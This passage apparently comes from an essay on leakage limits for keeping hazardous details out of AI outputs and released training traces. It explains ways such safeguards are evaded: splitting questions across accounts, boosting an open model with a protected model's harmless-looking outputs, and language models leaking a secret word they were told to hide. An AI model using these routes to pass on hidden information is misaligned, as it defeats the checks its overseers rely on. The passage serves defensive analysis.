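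The developer also has to specify what attackers already believe. In the bread example, an experienced baker might go from 90% to 100% sure of the temperature, a leakage of 0.15 bits. Someone who knows a little about baking might go from 10% to 90%, a leakage of 2.9 bits. Leaving the second person out of the assumed attackers would make the model look much safer than it is.

But the group can't include every possible attacker, because for any useful answer, some piece of outside knowledge would turn it into a disclosure. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved this in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, though they conceded that an attacker with that knowledge is "arguably contrived". Leaving out such attackers may therefore be reasonable, but someone still has to decide which ones to leave out.

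In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) propose a leakage limit that does not require modeling each attacker. If its assumptions about how the data arose hold, no attacker can become certain of details that are hard to predict from general knowledge of the population. Like differential privacy, though, the limit is designed to let a release reveal facts about the population as a whole, so it would not reliably hide a technique that appears in a thousand traces.

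### Counting everyone's answers

The number k is just as hard to determine. A company can count the questions from one account, but an attacker can open several accounts, share answers with other people and use other companies' models, so a limit on each account does little to limit total leakage. If the company instead divides one small leakage limit among all its users, each answer's share is close to zero and the model becomes nearly useless on the subject.

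A leakage limit may also need to count answers on unrelated subjects. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models received a secret word and then wrote short stories that never contained it. A guesser choosing between two options could still detect the secret's influence up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Telling the models to hide the word did not prevent this, because their avoidance of it was also detectable. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, but larger ones did. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports similar leaks from harmless outputs and concludes that mathematical guarantees on what a model generates may be necessary. The secrets in these experiments were in the prompt, so the results may not apply to facts a model learned in training.

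Attackers can combine a protected model's answers with other models as well as with other answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that harmless-looking outputs from protected models could raise an open model's hazardous ability, closing about 40% of the measured gap between it and an unrestricted leading model. The proposed limit could easily miss a gain like that because it tracks belief in listed conclusions, not general skill. Even if one company measured its own leakage perfectly, the total would not include what people do with its outputs elsewhere.

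### A fixed dataset instead of live answers

Some of these problems get easier when the limit applies to a set of training traces. The developer can treat the whole dataset as a single answer, so k is 1 and nobody has to guess how many questions attackers will ask. The developer can also check all the clues together before release. If one trace places the hidden number in 1–8 and another places it in 8–15, together they reveal that it is 8. Checking the whole dataset can catch this overlap, which checking each trace separately would miss.

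The limit also suits ordinary generalization better than differential privacy does, because a fixed rewriting rule can't satisfy differential privacy, but someone could estimate how much it leaks. For the hidden number, replacing the exact value with "1–8" or "9–16" leaks 0.0625 bits on average.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that further processing can't increase the expected leakage, and the faulty composition result doesn't affect this proof. If a set of traces meets the limit, a model trained only on those traces meets it too, however many questions an attacker asks. Real models also learn from web text, so the assumed attackers would have to include people who already know everything in the rest of the training data or can get it from the model.

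A published dataset is harder to correct than a live service. If a new textbook makes a detail easier to infer, a company can tighten the limit on its model's answers, but it can't recall traces that people have downloaded. The developer's assumptions about attackers therefore have to hold for years. Another developer may also release traces about the same details, and the two datasets then count as two answers even if each developer set k at 1. Dwork and Naor's proof applies to published data as well as live answers, so it also limits what a fixed dataset can guarantee.

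An average is also a poor safeguard for something that happens only once. If applied to a whole dataset, the system of random blanks could have a 1% chance of publishing every trace unchanged and otherwise publish nothing. This could meet the limit, but few developers would accept that risk of releasing everything they wanted to hide.

A developer could instead measure the leakage of the particular dataset it plans to release. For each hidden detail, people with suitable expertise would estimate the probability of each of several options before and after reading the traces. The change in their belief in the true option gives the leakage directly, without averaging over numbers that the developer knows to be wrong. The options would have to include substitutes that work, and the result would hold only for readers who know about as much as the people in the test.
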